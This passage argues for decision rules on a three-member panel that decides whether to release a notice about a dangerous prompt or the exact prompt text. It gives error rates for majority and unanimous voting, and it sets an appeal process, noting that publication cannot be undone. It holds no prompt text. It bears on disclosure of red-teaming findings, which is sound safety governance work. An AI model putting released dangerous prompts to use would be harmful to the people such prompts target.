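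The panel should need more agreement to open the exact prompt than to release a notice. If each of the three members independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would wrongly open a dangerous prompt about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all three had to agree. The unanimous rule would also wrongly keep a harmless prompt sealed about 27% of the time. That rate is high, but the finder can appeal again when there is new evidence, such as another year of failed tests. An appeal against opening a prompt has to finish before anyone puts the text in a permanent record, because it can't be removed afterward.
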